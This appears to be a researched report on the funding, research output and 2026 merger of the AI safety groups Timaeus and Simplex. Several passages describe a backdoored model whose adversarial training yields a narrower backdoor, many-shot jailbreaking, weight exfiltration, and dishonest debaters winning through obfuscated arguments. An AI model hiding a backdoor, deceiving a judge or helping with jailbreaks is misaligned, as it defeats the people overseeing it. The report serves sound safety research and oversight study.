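*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (July 2026) addresses a related problem, how to draw particular behaviour out of a model. It steers the model by optimizing what its subtitle calls a "latent posterior", without using backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients. According to the paper, such methods could support safety testing but could also help people search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

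## How the two organizations were funded, 2023 to early 2026

Timaeus and Simplex paid for their researchers and computing with grants, mostly from private donors. Timaeus's income is fairly easy to trace because several of its funders publish what they give. Simplex's is harder to trace because the amounts given by two of its four known funders are not public.

### Who the funders are

Between them, the two organizations had eight main sources of money:

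- Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. Other people can also donate through its site.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Lightspeed Grants ran alongside SFF in 2023 with its own evaluators. Tallinn was the largest donor to both.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, often to individuals, for work on risks to humanity's future.
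- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donations for AI safety projects.
- Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and also funds outside research.
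- The Astera Institute is a private funder of scientific research.

To choose grants, each SFF evaluator estimates how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. For example, the first $100,000 may look very useful and the next $100,000 less so. An algorithm distributes the money by letting the evaluators take turns, and they then discuss the result and revise their estimates. This process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), so an SFF grant is weaker evidence of general agreement than it may appear.

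The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes speculation grants, smaller awards that it approves before a round ends and deducts from any larger final award. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) required applicants to that year's round to request one.

### Timaeus's grants

| When | Funder | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | First funding for the research |
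| Late 2023 | SFF | $426,000 | General support |
| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 | Often counted as part of the SFF grant |
| By mid-2024 | Long-Term Future Fund and Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not public | Perhaps $200,000 together |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | $80,680 | Timaeus had asked for $670,000 |
| Late 2024 | SFF | $343,000 | Includes a $40,000 speculation grant |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Two grants |
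| 2025 | SFF | $276,000 | $206,000 of it depended on outside donations |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million | Manifund's figure |
| Not public | AISI | Not public | Included the work on compression |

The SFF figures are recommendations, and SFF warns that some may not become grants.

When the team asked Manifund to support six months of research in 2023, it had also applied to Lightspeed and SFF but had no other funding. The four regrantors were Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Explaining the choice on Manifund's behalf in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) wrote that Hubinger had taught Hoogland at MATS and so knew things about him that an ordinary donor could not. Richardson also cited the team's experience and endorsements by Kosoy and Wentworth. He admitted that he could not judge for himself whether the agenda would succeed.

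Hoogland told Manifund that the money let the team start months earlier. Because the grants were public, other funders could see who was backing the work, and he was fairly sure this helped Timaeus win its later SFF grant. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later funding anyway. If he was right, the first regrants mainly saved time.

Richardson gives the SFF grant as $500,000, while a later Manifund post (2026) about its early regrants gives $455,000. The later figure is more accurate, since SFF's table lists $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed, a total of $455,400.

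The same table includes $20,000 for the organizers of the SLT summit and $50,900 from Lightspeed for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". The second grant presumably went to Liam Carroll, then an independent researcher. This research agenda therefore received somewhat more money in 2023 than Timaeus itself did.

### The shortfall of 2024

By mid-2024, Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff, compared with five or six people at its launch. Timaeus said in its second Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that it had raised $800,000 since October 2023, enough to last until 1 January 2025. If that total includes the first regrants, about $200,000 came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

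Timaeus asked for another $670,000 to apply its methods to safety problems over eight months. Most of the money was for salaries, with $355,000 for researchers and research assistants and $145,000 for the core team and support staff. A further $85,000 would cover a reserve and the fees of its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its accounts. The remainder was $55,000 for computing and $30,000 for travel. The computing budget was small for what Timaeus later tried to do. At the 2025 price of about $5,000 per checkpoint, it would have covered susceptibility measurements on only 11 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B.

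Donors, including Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave $80,680, or 12 percent of the request. Gleave praised Timaeus for quickly building a strong team and producing research, and gave it some credit for making the study of training popular in interpretability. He did not know SLT well enough to say whether the approach could work, and he wanted more evidence because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained less than he had hoped. But if SLT proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognize it and move on to something useful.

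Gleave therefore donated partly because he thought the team would be willing to abandon the theory if it failed. This is a reasonable way to fund an early project, but it means his donation is not evidence that SLT works. It also depends on the team recognizing failure, and the team had set no threshold for that.

The proposed budget was about $84,000 a month, so the Manifund donations would last slightly less than a month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $343,000 later in the year (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024), enough for about four months. Open Philanthropy's grants the following January would cover about a year and a half. Timaeus received them in the month its money had been due to run out, so the SFF award may have covered a short gap.

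### Larger grants in 2025

Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records the two grants from January 2025, totalling $1,557,000, and Open Philanthropy's own list has the same entry. The stated reason is that Timaeus wanted to use SLT to understand how training data and architecture determine the way models generalize, which could lead to valuable applications in alignment. By early 2025 the funder was describing the agenda in terms of generalization, which Kosoy had wanted at its centre, and did not mention phase transitions.

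Manifund says that Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, one of $2 million and one of $1.5 million. Most likely, the $1.5 million is a rounded total for the two January grants and the $2 million came later in the year. But Manifund gives no source for either figure, and only the January grants appear in the funder's record. Timaeus therefore received at least $1.56 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and perhaps more than $3.5 million.

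AISI also became a funder. In an August 2026 note closing the second Manifund project, Hoogland listed it with Coefficient Giving and SFF among the sources that had kept Timaeus going, and said it had funded the paper on compression by Urdshals and colleagues. He did not say how much AISI gave. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a programme that offered up to £1 million per project, but Hoogland did not say whether Timaeus's grant came from it. AISI was also a research partner, and about half of Resolution's founding team later came from there.

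The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) contribution fell to $276,000, most of it conditional on donations from others. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Timaeus would receive $70,000 as a speculation grant and up to $206,000 as a matching pledge. Under a matching pledge, the donor adds a set amount for each dollar others give, up to a limit. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make organizations less dependent on Tallinn. Applicants who accepted one also scored higher in the evaluation, because the algorithm counted the outside money they would have to raise.

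One possible reason for the smaller award is that Timaeus now had a richer funder. In a comment on Manifund's post, a reader recalled that SFF evaluators had been less willing to support projects they expected Coefficient Giving to fund. Manifund calls a related problem "funder chicken", in which each donor holds back, hoping another will pay. SFF's evaluators still saw a use for more money at Timaeus. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated larger budgets, under which Timaeus would receive another $100,000 if the round grew by $5 million, or $450,000 if it grew by $15 million. The $450,000 would be 3 percent of the extra $15 million, whereas Timaeus received 0.8 percent of the actual round.

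Timaeus also changed its legal form. SFF sent its 2023 and 2024 awards to Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor, and its 2025 award directly to Timaeus Research Inc. American charities must make their tax returns public, but a sponsored project usually does not file its own, so Timaeus's early income would be included in Ashgro's accounts with that of its other projects. Hoogland wrote in the closing note that Timaeus had "grown a lot" since the 2024 proposal, without giving a number of staff.

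### Simplex's grants

| When | Funder | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $75,500 | For "Shai Interpretability Research" |
| 2024 | Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not public | Initial seed donation |
| Late 2024 | SFF | $74,000 | Includes a $45,000 speculation grant |
| By August 2025 | Astera Institute | Not public | |

SFF's table lists only a surname for the Lightspeed grant, but the subject and date fit the grant that paid for Shai and Riechers's first experiments. The Tactical Opportunities Fund then provided what Simplex called its initial seed funding.

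In mid-2024, Simplex still consisted only of its two founders, and it sought money on Manifund to hire four people for a year. When Kidd, who helps lead MATS, asked about its other applications, Shai told him that SFF had committed $30,000 in speculation grants and would not decide on the rest until the end of September. The speculation grants eventually reached $45,000 and the full award $74,000, which SFF sent through Epistea, a Czech nonprofit.

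The SFF award was small for what Simplex wanted to do. Timaeus had budgeted about $157,000 a year for each researcher or research assistant. At that rate, Simplex's four hires would have cost about $630,000 a year, and the award would have paid one person for less than six months.

In 2024, SFF's six main evaluators gave Timaeus its entire $343,000 award but gave Simplex only $5,000. Simplex's other $69,000 came from a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages the estimates of all twelve real ones. This suggests that many evaluators saw some value in Simplex but few made it a priority. Timaeus got nothing from the simulated evaluator, perhaps because the main evaluators had already given it so much that another dollar looked more useful elsewhere.

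Simplex does not appear in SFF's 2025 recommendations, which do not show whether it applied. Mahalingam (2025) introduced it as an Astera grantee in *Understanding intelligence*, an August interview for Astera's website. Simplex's two grants with known amounts total $149,500. That could not have supported a growing team for two years, so most of its income probably came from Astera, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, or donors who have not made their grants public.

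### A small circle of donors and advisers

Timaeus depended on fewer people than its long list of funders suggests. Tallinn provided about $868,000 through SFF and Lightspeed, plus the matching pledge. In the 2023 round, he also supported MATS, where Hoogland and Riechers trained, and the Long-Term Future Fund, another of Timaeus's donors. Excluding the matching pledge, Open Philanthropy supplied about 59 percent of Timaeus's confirmed income before the merger. Manifund's additional $2 million would raise that share to about 77 percent.

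Several of the grantmakers knew the team. Hubinger and Kidd had links to Hoogland through MATS, and Hubinger became an adviser to Timaeus. Gleave disclosed that he met Timaeus staff about once a month as an informal adviser, and that Hoogland worked in FAR.AI's shared office, which might earn a little money if Timaeus expanded. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and said Manifund allows such conflicts as long as the donor discloses them.

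Regranting is meant to make use of these connections. Someone who has worked with a researcher can spot talent before there are papers to judge and can decide quickly. But the endorsements were not independent of one another. Hoogland believed that the first regrants helped persuade later funders, so the later grants may partly reflect trust in the earlier donors rather than a new assessment of the research.

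### The claim of a 53-fold return

In 2026, after Coefficient Giving had awarded Resolution $160 million, Manifund calculated a 53-fold return on its first regrants to Timaeus. The donors received no money, because the calculation only treats Timaeus as if it were a start-up selling shares in the good it will do, which Manifund calls "impact equity".

Manifund counts all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that every round sells the same fraction of the organization. If that fraction is *f* and the round raises R dollars, the whole organization is worth R/*f*. When two years are compared, *f* cancels, and the growth in value is just the ratio of the sums raised. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. For 2026, Manifund credits it with 20 percent of Resolution's grant:

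(0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 = $32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53.

On this basis, the original $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting. Manifund considers 20 percent conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. It chose a share below half because Geoffrey Irving, who came from AISI, might deserve much of the credit.

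The result depends heavily on these choices. Manifund counts the full $160 million, but Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the award as $108 million plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund also ignores dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes as a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, an early donor would have kept 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the original stake.

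| Assumption changed | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Count only the unconditional $108 million | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| Include dilution of 20 percent per round | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Give Timaeus 10 percent of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Give Timaeus 50 percent of the credit | 133-fold | $19.1 million |

Counting only the unconditional money reduces the value to roughly the size of the whole regranting budget. Accounting for dilution as well would reduce it to about half that budget.

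The larger problem is that the calculation measures money raised. A start-up's shares ultimately have value because the company may make profits, whereas a grant to a nonprofit is money a donor spends in the hope of a later benefit. The calculated return would still be 53-fold if Resolution spent all $160 million and learned nothing useful about alignment, and it would have been zero if Timaeus had made an important discovery and then closed for lack of funds.

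Later funding is some evidence about an organization's work, since a large funder presumably examines that work before committing so much. But Coefficient Giving was funding the plans of a new and much larger organization, so its decision is only indirect evidence about what Timaeus had found. Manifund also chose this example in hindsight. When Manifund (2026) repeated the figure in an appeal for its next regranting programme, it put Timaeus first in a list of its greatest successes, drawn up with help from an AI model that ranked its past regrants.

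A better argument for Manifund is that it makes grants quickly, which Hoogland's account supports. Manifund wants donors who back good projects early to gain more influence over later funding, and a reader suggested that large funders could repay small ones that gave first. Either change would encourage donors to act quickly. But if the reward depended on how much a project later raised, it would also encourage them to back teams that are good at raising money, whether or not their theories are right.

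## What was promised, what was delivered, and how outsiders judged it

Timaeus and Simplex both published plans before doing the work, so anyone can compare the plans with the results. The comparison is easiest for Timaeus's 2024 request on Manifund, which listed four projects with a submission date for each. In August 2026, Hoogland accounted for each project.

### Four projects on immediate safety problems

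Timaeus received 12 percent of the money it had asked for. Hoogland wrote in a closing note that the team did not try to complete all four projects, both because of this shortfall and because priorities changed as the research went on.

| Project | Question | Submission planned for | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | How does a model's way of computing change over a very long prompt? | Early 2025 | Not done; a paper on related questions appeared in July 2026 |
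| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | Why can safety training hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it? | May 2025 | Led to a position paper and to *Patterning* |
| Backdoor detection | Can the LLC reveal inputs that a model secretly treats differently? | May 2025 | Not built; someone else did similar work |
| Understanding-based evaluations | Can a test measure how a model reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right? | September 2025 | Never published; some ideas went into the compression paper |

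Timaeus started with the evaluations and worked on them with AISI under the name "singular psychometrics". The project aimed to use the LLC to tell a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that could really solve such problems. In early 2025 Hoogland expected to finish by the end of March and promised a final update in April. The update came 16 months late. He explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, such as the importance of item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. That is a sensible reason to drop the project, but Timaeus published nothing from it, so outsiders still don't know whether the LLC can separate memorization from understanding in a large model.

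A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Timaeus had expected the data-refined LLC to detect the different computation that a trigger causes. According to Hoogland, someone outside Timaeus proposed and successfully completed a similar project using the Bayesian influence function. This could be the best example of an outsider using one of Timaeus's tools on a safety problem, but Hoogland's note doesn't include a name, title or detection rate, so readers can't check the claim from the note alone.

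The project on simplicity biases began with an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a backdoor into a language model, then tried to remove it with adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. The model instead learned a more specific backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that SGD is biased toward the simpler modification, and Timaeus hoped to make this guess precise with the free energy formula. The conceptual side of the project became the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. Hoogland says the applied side continues in *Patterning* and targets biases in reward models, which score answers during training. But the experiments that Wang and Murfet described in January 2026 were about induction heads and nested parentheses, and neither tests the guess about backdoors.

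Timaeus never started the project on many-shot jailbreaking, which means filling a long prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model produces it too. It had begun a fifth project with the Gradient Institute, a research nonprofit in Sydney, to measure how easily further training can undo safety training in open models of about 7 billion parameters. A paper was due in early 2025, but the closing note mentions only the four projects in the table.

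None of the four projects produced its planned results. Some of this was inevitable with an eighth of the budget, and the team also did work that nobody had planned. Timaeus's main tools in 2025, susceptibilities and the Bayesian influence function, do not appear in the proposal. Donors who backed the team were better served than donors who wanted those particular projects.

### Timaeus's other deadlines

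The 2023 proposal to Manifund promised an analysis of Anthropic's toy network and a similar study of induction heads, and both were public by February 2024. It also predicted concrete new alignment techniques by the middle of 2025. Susceptibilities came out in 2025, but they only help researchers interpret a network. Patterning, which is meant to change one, followed in January 2026 and had worked only in small transformers. The proposal had offered a confidential risk assessment too, but outsiders can't tell what came of it.

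In its review of 2024, published in early 2025, Timaeus set a more ambitious schedule. It planned to finish two projects with AISI by April: the psychometrics work and a study of weight exfiltration, which is the theft of a model's parameters. The exfiltration study, on how far a thief could compress the stolen file, led to the compression paper, which came out in October 2025. Timaeus also planned to scale its techniques to models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions, but the largest model in the compression study had 6.9 billion.

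The team was optimistic in the review because it had found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even for large models, although consistent estimates can still be wrong. Sampling near a trained model also takes more memory than training it. In the same review, the team hoped to show safety improvements for current frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 6 to 12 months. Nothing Timaeus published in that time showed such improvements on a frontier model.

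### Simplex's two-year plan

Simplex divided its 2024 plan into stress tests, benchmarks and a science of AI abilities. It has made the most progress on the stress tests. Its researchers have found the predicted geometry in recurrent networks, mixtures of sources, processes too complex for any finite hidden Markov model, and data with five parallel parts.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a later paper on interacting agents, shows how the saving from separate beliefs can be lost. It calculates what an observer of two linked processes must keep track of. An observer who sees the symbols of both can hold two separate beliefs, which take 8 dimensions. If either stream of symbols is hidden, the beliefs become entangled and take 22 dimensions, even though the observer receives less information. Text often leaves out part of what it depends on, so language models may frequently be in the second situation.

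The plan also included training transformers on a selection of Wikipedia articles. No such study appeared in the publication list on Simplex's website as of February 2026. The closest work is Levinson's preliminary search in Gemma. The near-term goals in Simplex's 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Research Scientist*, still include methods that recover belief geometry from real language models without supervision, and tools reliable enough to matter for safety. A winning project at the 2024 hackathon had already proposed an unsupervised method, as Simplex noted in its progress report, but making it work on language has taken more than two years.

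Simplex has not yet published the benchmarks it wanted to build for grading sparse autoencoders on networks whose beliefs it could calculate. The page for its mentoring stream at MATS still lists this as a possible project. Levinson did a small version when he first tried his method on a network with known beliefs, but he tested only one method on one network. A benchmark would need a fixed set of networks and a scoring rule so that people could compare competing methods.

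For the science of abilities, Simplex has a theory of in-context learning that closely predicts the loss of small networks. Its publication list includes neither the abstraction experiment with two alphabets nor a project to explain why networks trained on Othello represent the board relative to the current player. Simplex had described the Othello project as under way in 2024.

Generalization to unfamiliar data matters most to safety researchers, but it may be harder for the theory than anything it has handled so far. Simplex says in its progress report that representations over the training data depend largely on the data itself, while behaviour outside that data will also depend on the architecture. This is close to the failure it had warned donors about, in which architectural details matter too much for its approach to help. Simplex plans to study this generalization by combining its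 accounts of attention and in-context learning.

The nonprofit is more confident on its website, where it suggests that the work on factored representations will let researchers "surgically intervene" on small subspaces of large models. The supporting experiments used small networks and artificial data, and Levinson's attempt to steer a large model was inconclusive.

### Papers, reviewers and reuse

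The table counts papers by the year they first appeared. The Timaeus count includes papers that the organization claims in its reports or that its staff wrote or co-wrote, and it may miss some. The Simplex count comes from the publication list of February 2026.

| Year | Timaeus | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | – |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| 2026, part of the year | 4 | 1 |

Timaeus's total of 18 slightly overstates its output. Its collaborators had mostly or entirely finished the two papers from 2023 before it launched, and they later merged one of them with a paper from 2024. Timaeus is also the larger group, with eight staff in early 2025 and up to four more about to join.

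At least three of Timaeus's papers reached the main programme of a machine learning conference. AISTATS 2025 accepted the merged paper on estimating the LLC, ICLR 2025 gave the study of attention heads a spotlight, and ICML 2026 accepted *Patterning*. The study of stages in two small transformers won best paper at an ICML workshop. By February 2026, Simplex had two main-conference papers, the original fractal result at NeurIPS and the work on attention at ICML, plus the LoRA study at a NeurIPS workshop. Its other three papers were preprints, including those with the broadest claims, on in-context learning, quantum representations and factored beliefs, so formal review has so far covered the narrower part of Simplex's work.

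Conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and seldom repeat the experiments. Reuse by other people is a better sign that a result holds up. Citation is the weakest form of reuse, because it shows only that someone knew of the work. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites Simplex's first and latest papers, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites Levinson's study three months after it appeared. The researchers who prompted Qwen with sequences from Mess3 went further by testing Simplex's prediction in a model that Simplex had not trained.

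Gleave gave an early example for Timaeus in his 2024 comment on Manifund, pointing out that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, had begun its own work in the style of developmental interpretability. Studying a network during training doesn't require SLT, so EleutherAI's interest supports the developmental half of the original agenda more than the mathematical half.

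Both groups have also released work that others can try. In its first months, Timaeus published a Python package called devinterp, with documentation and introductory notebooks. By July 2026, Timaeus's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed 1,943 models. Many of their names differ only in a training setting, so the number mainly reflects large sets of systematic experiments. The newest names refer to reinforcement learning on language models with 410 million and a billion parameters, a more complex setting than the gridworlds of the regret paper. Simplex's website has a demonstration in which a recurrent network with 42 parameters trains in the visitor's browser and gradually forms the belief fractal.

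### Training researchers

Timaeus's founders were teaching before the organization had a public name. The 2023 Berkeley summit produced more than 30 hours of recorded lectures. A four-day workshop in Amsterdam followed in September, and a two-day hackathon with AI safety groups in Melbourne in October. The next event was a week-long conference in Oxford with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Senior researchers stayed two more days to hear about long-term open problems. By February 2024 the team had spoken at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

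The founders also took on trainees through MATS. According to MATS's *Developmental Interpretability*, applicants spent ten hours on a small open problem and submitted a write-up of their progress. They did not need to know SLT, and the mentors prioritized people who could quickly get machine learning experiments running. Murfet met the group online once a week, while Hoogland met trainees individually and more often.

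A few individual cases show people staying in the field, which attendance figures don't. Liam Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts were independent researchers when they helped with the study of transformer stages, and both had positions at Timaeus by mid-2024. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, entered the field through PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship. He derived further terms of the free energy formula, including constant terms like the one that the successful prediction for the toy network had depended on. PIBBSS thinks he might not have moved into the area otherwise, although it has an interest in saying so. Timaeus had hoped to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, but its review of that year does not mention one.

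Simplex's mentoring is easier to connect with results. Two of its four papers from 2025 have MATS fellows as first authors, Piotrowski on attention and Ward on reasoning. The founders met their fellows in person at the start to teach them the theory, then weekly to discuss problems. Simplex also mentored at PIBBSS. Mentoring let a group that began with two people try out ideas and possible colleagues with few resources. Its February 2026 paper on factored representations has nine authors.

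Few people seem to have moved between Timaeus and Simplex. The clearest link is Gietelink Oldenziel, who was on Timaeus's founding team and co-wrote Simplex's first paper. The organizations also worked together on events. Timaeus lists Simplex and PIBBSS as its partners for ODYSSEY 2025, a five-day conference on theoretical alignment in Berkeley that August. From November to mid-December, Timaeus also helped run a research period at the University of Sydney for mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no way into the field.

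### What outsiders said

Few people have criticized the science in detail since Kosoy's review and the exchange with Skalse. Later judgments come mostly from donors and people who compile lists, and both groups had little time to study the mathematics.

The SFF awards are an example. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), one of the fund's recommenders in 2024 and 2025, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on heuristics. He also favours technical research outside the mainstream, which would help groups like these two.

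He also leaves an organization out of his published reviews, without saying so, if he expects that his full opinion would not help it. He tells readers that local knowledge is the best basis for giving and that anyone planning a large donation should do their own research. For a theory-driven group, a good review from a donor in his position would mean that a sympathetic reader in a hurry found the group promising, but it could not settle whether SLT or computational mechanics describes large networks.

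The Shallow Review, an annual survey of AI safety research, maps the field without ranking anyone. In its section *Representation structure and geometry*, Simplex is listed first, and 4 of the 13 papers are Simplex's. Another, *Embryology of a Language Model*, is from Timaeus. The estimate for the whole area is 10 to 50 full-time researchers, so Simplex is prominent in a small field. The section includes no criticism of any paper. Its list shows that by 2025 an outside observer could group both nonprofits' work under one question, the shape of a network's representations, much as Shai had suggested to Filan.

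A commenter on Simplex's progress report asked whether research this basic would end up helping capabilities more than safety, and how confident the team was about it. Timaeus had named the same risk in its announcement. Under Timaeus's first progress report, one reader offered congratulations and asked for a reading list, and another linked to one.

Timaeus's own leaders were harsher than any of these reviewers. In the June 2026 post that launched Resolution, they and their co-founders wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". That includes Timaeus as well as Simplex, which they praised by name. They also credited Murfet's agenda with practical applications at the billion-parameter scale. The two statements are compatible because Timaeus had described frontier models as having hundreds of billions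 of parameters, and measuring a model is much easier than changing how companies build one.

The founders had a reason to emphasize the failure, since they were arguing for a bigger organization. But one example of a company changing its training because of SLT or computational mechanics would refute them, and neither Hoogland's closing note nor Simplex's account of its results includes one.

In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution blames speed and resources, contrasting theory done "at academic speed or in small nonprofits" with the faster feedback and larger budgets of AI developers. The record so far fits that explanation. It would also fit the explanation that the theories work well on small networks but are less useful on large ones, which more money would not fix.

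## 2026: Timaeus merges into Resolution and Simplex stays independent

Timaeus's leaders believed that small organizations were too slow, so in June 2026 they joined members of AISI's alignment team in launching Sequent, a nonprofit with its main office in Berkeley. Sequent aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, while Timaeus had about 20 people shortly before the merger. Four of Sequent's seven founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three, Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist and took the same role at Sequent. At OpenAI and DeepMind, he had helped establish training from human feedback, now a standard way of making chatbots behave as their developers want.

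The founders changed the name two weeks later, after learning that a friend and former colleague had launched a start-up called Sequent about a month before them. Resolution says its new name comes from both a procedure for finding proofs in logic and the resolution of singularities, the subject of Hironaka's theorem, on which Watanabe's proof depends.

In the second week of July, Resolution announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, including an unconditional base of $108 million. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, so they must have been talking by the end of May, before the public launch. The founders had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and the base alone falls within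 that range. The base is also more than 20 times the total of Timaeus's earlier grants of known size, even with Manifund's unconfirmed $2 million included. The money will pay for staff, the use of AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models. Resolution did not say in the announcement how long the money should last.

### The case for a large organization

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, the founders want good reasons to expect that it will behave well. AI companies mostly study the models they already have. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that evidence from these models may not carry over to systems too capable for people to supervise. For example, his team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After the team also trained it on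 poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems. Irving accepts that better models generalize better, but he thinks the companies rely on this too heavily.

He sees two other ways to learn about future systems. Researchers can design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later, or they can describe the future system mathematically and work out how it would behave. The second approach could lead to what Resolution calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough data and time. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms. The founders do not expect to prove one for neural networks, but they hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. Timaeus was already in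 a similar position with SLT, whose theorems describe an ideal learner.

Irving thinks superintelligence could take ten years but is most likely two to three years away. The founders think small nonprofits cannot affect the largest models in that time, because they lack the engineers and the money for automated research. These nonprofits may also lack the security that a company would demand before sharing an unreleased model. A large organization can pay for these things once and share them among many projects.

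Distance between groups is another drawback. If researchers in different organizations exchange ideas every six months, they will have only six exchanges in three years. The history of Timaeus and Simplex gives this point some support. Shai thought the two groups were pursuing very similar questions, and their theories lead to the same formula for predicting biased coins, yet they ran separate research programmes.

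Irving's team at AISI had tried the opposite approach, funding outside researchers through its Alignment Project. UK AISI reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It chose 60 projects in its first round and had £27 million available, an average of at most £450,000 each. Irving described the Alignment Project as a bet on building up the field, and Resolution as a shift towards machines.

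The founders saw signs that AI could now do part of the research. Since late 2025, coding agents had been good enough to run experiments. AI models had also begun to make progress in mathematics. They cite the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They acknowledge that models still lack the best human researchers' judgment about which problems matter.

Theory is supposed to make this automation safer. An AI system can produce a lot of research that looks sound but is wrong, and requiring both a proof and an experiment for a result should expose more of the mistakes. Irving adds that computers can check proofs automatically, and that AI models do best on tasks with such checks.

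A valid proof, however, does not show that its definitions describe a real network. The founders themselves say that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In SLT, for example, nobody described here doubted Watanabe's theorems, and Timaeus spent its time finding out whether they apply to networks trained by SGD. Faster theorem-proving would not have settled that question, though more computing would have helped with part of it. At the 2025 price of about $5,000 per checkpoint, 1 percent of the base grant would pay for susceptibility measurements on more than 200 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. The extra computing would not reveal the true learning coefficient of a large language model.

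### Knobs and settings

The founders say SLT is not enough by itself. Resolution's launch post says the theory might show when to intervene in training to have the most influence on a model's behaviour (the "knobs"), but it cannot determine what that behaviour should be (the settings).

In their experiment with parentheses, Wang and Murfet could push networks towards either rule, but they knew which one was correct only because they already understood parentheses. Developers will not have that advantage when a model can answer a question better than they can.

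Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. In one of these methods, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

Experiments with people have already shown how this can fail. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say that something was wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that a real mistake would be easy to point out. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Irving says they have no good solution to it.

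The founders think a theory of learning could help, because the danger depends on which strategies models tend to learn. They also raise the problem of reachable equilibria. Even if debate is safe once both models have settled into their best strategies, that doesn't help if training never gets them there.

SLT is weakest on this question because it describes which solutions are most probable for a Bayesian learner, while the founders need to know which ones SGD will reach. The most encouraging evidence so far is *Patterning*, which changed the results of ordinary training, but only in very small transformers.

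Irving suggested studying the question by saving perhaps 1,000 checkpoints of a small model and arranging them as a map, with branches where training could go towards good or bad behaviour. Researchers could then look for a test that shows when a branch is near. This is close to the original plan of developmental interpretability, which was to find and watch the critical moments in training. Irving's proposal was still only an idea in 2026, and he did not say that SLT would provide the test.

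### One theory among several

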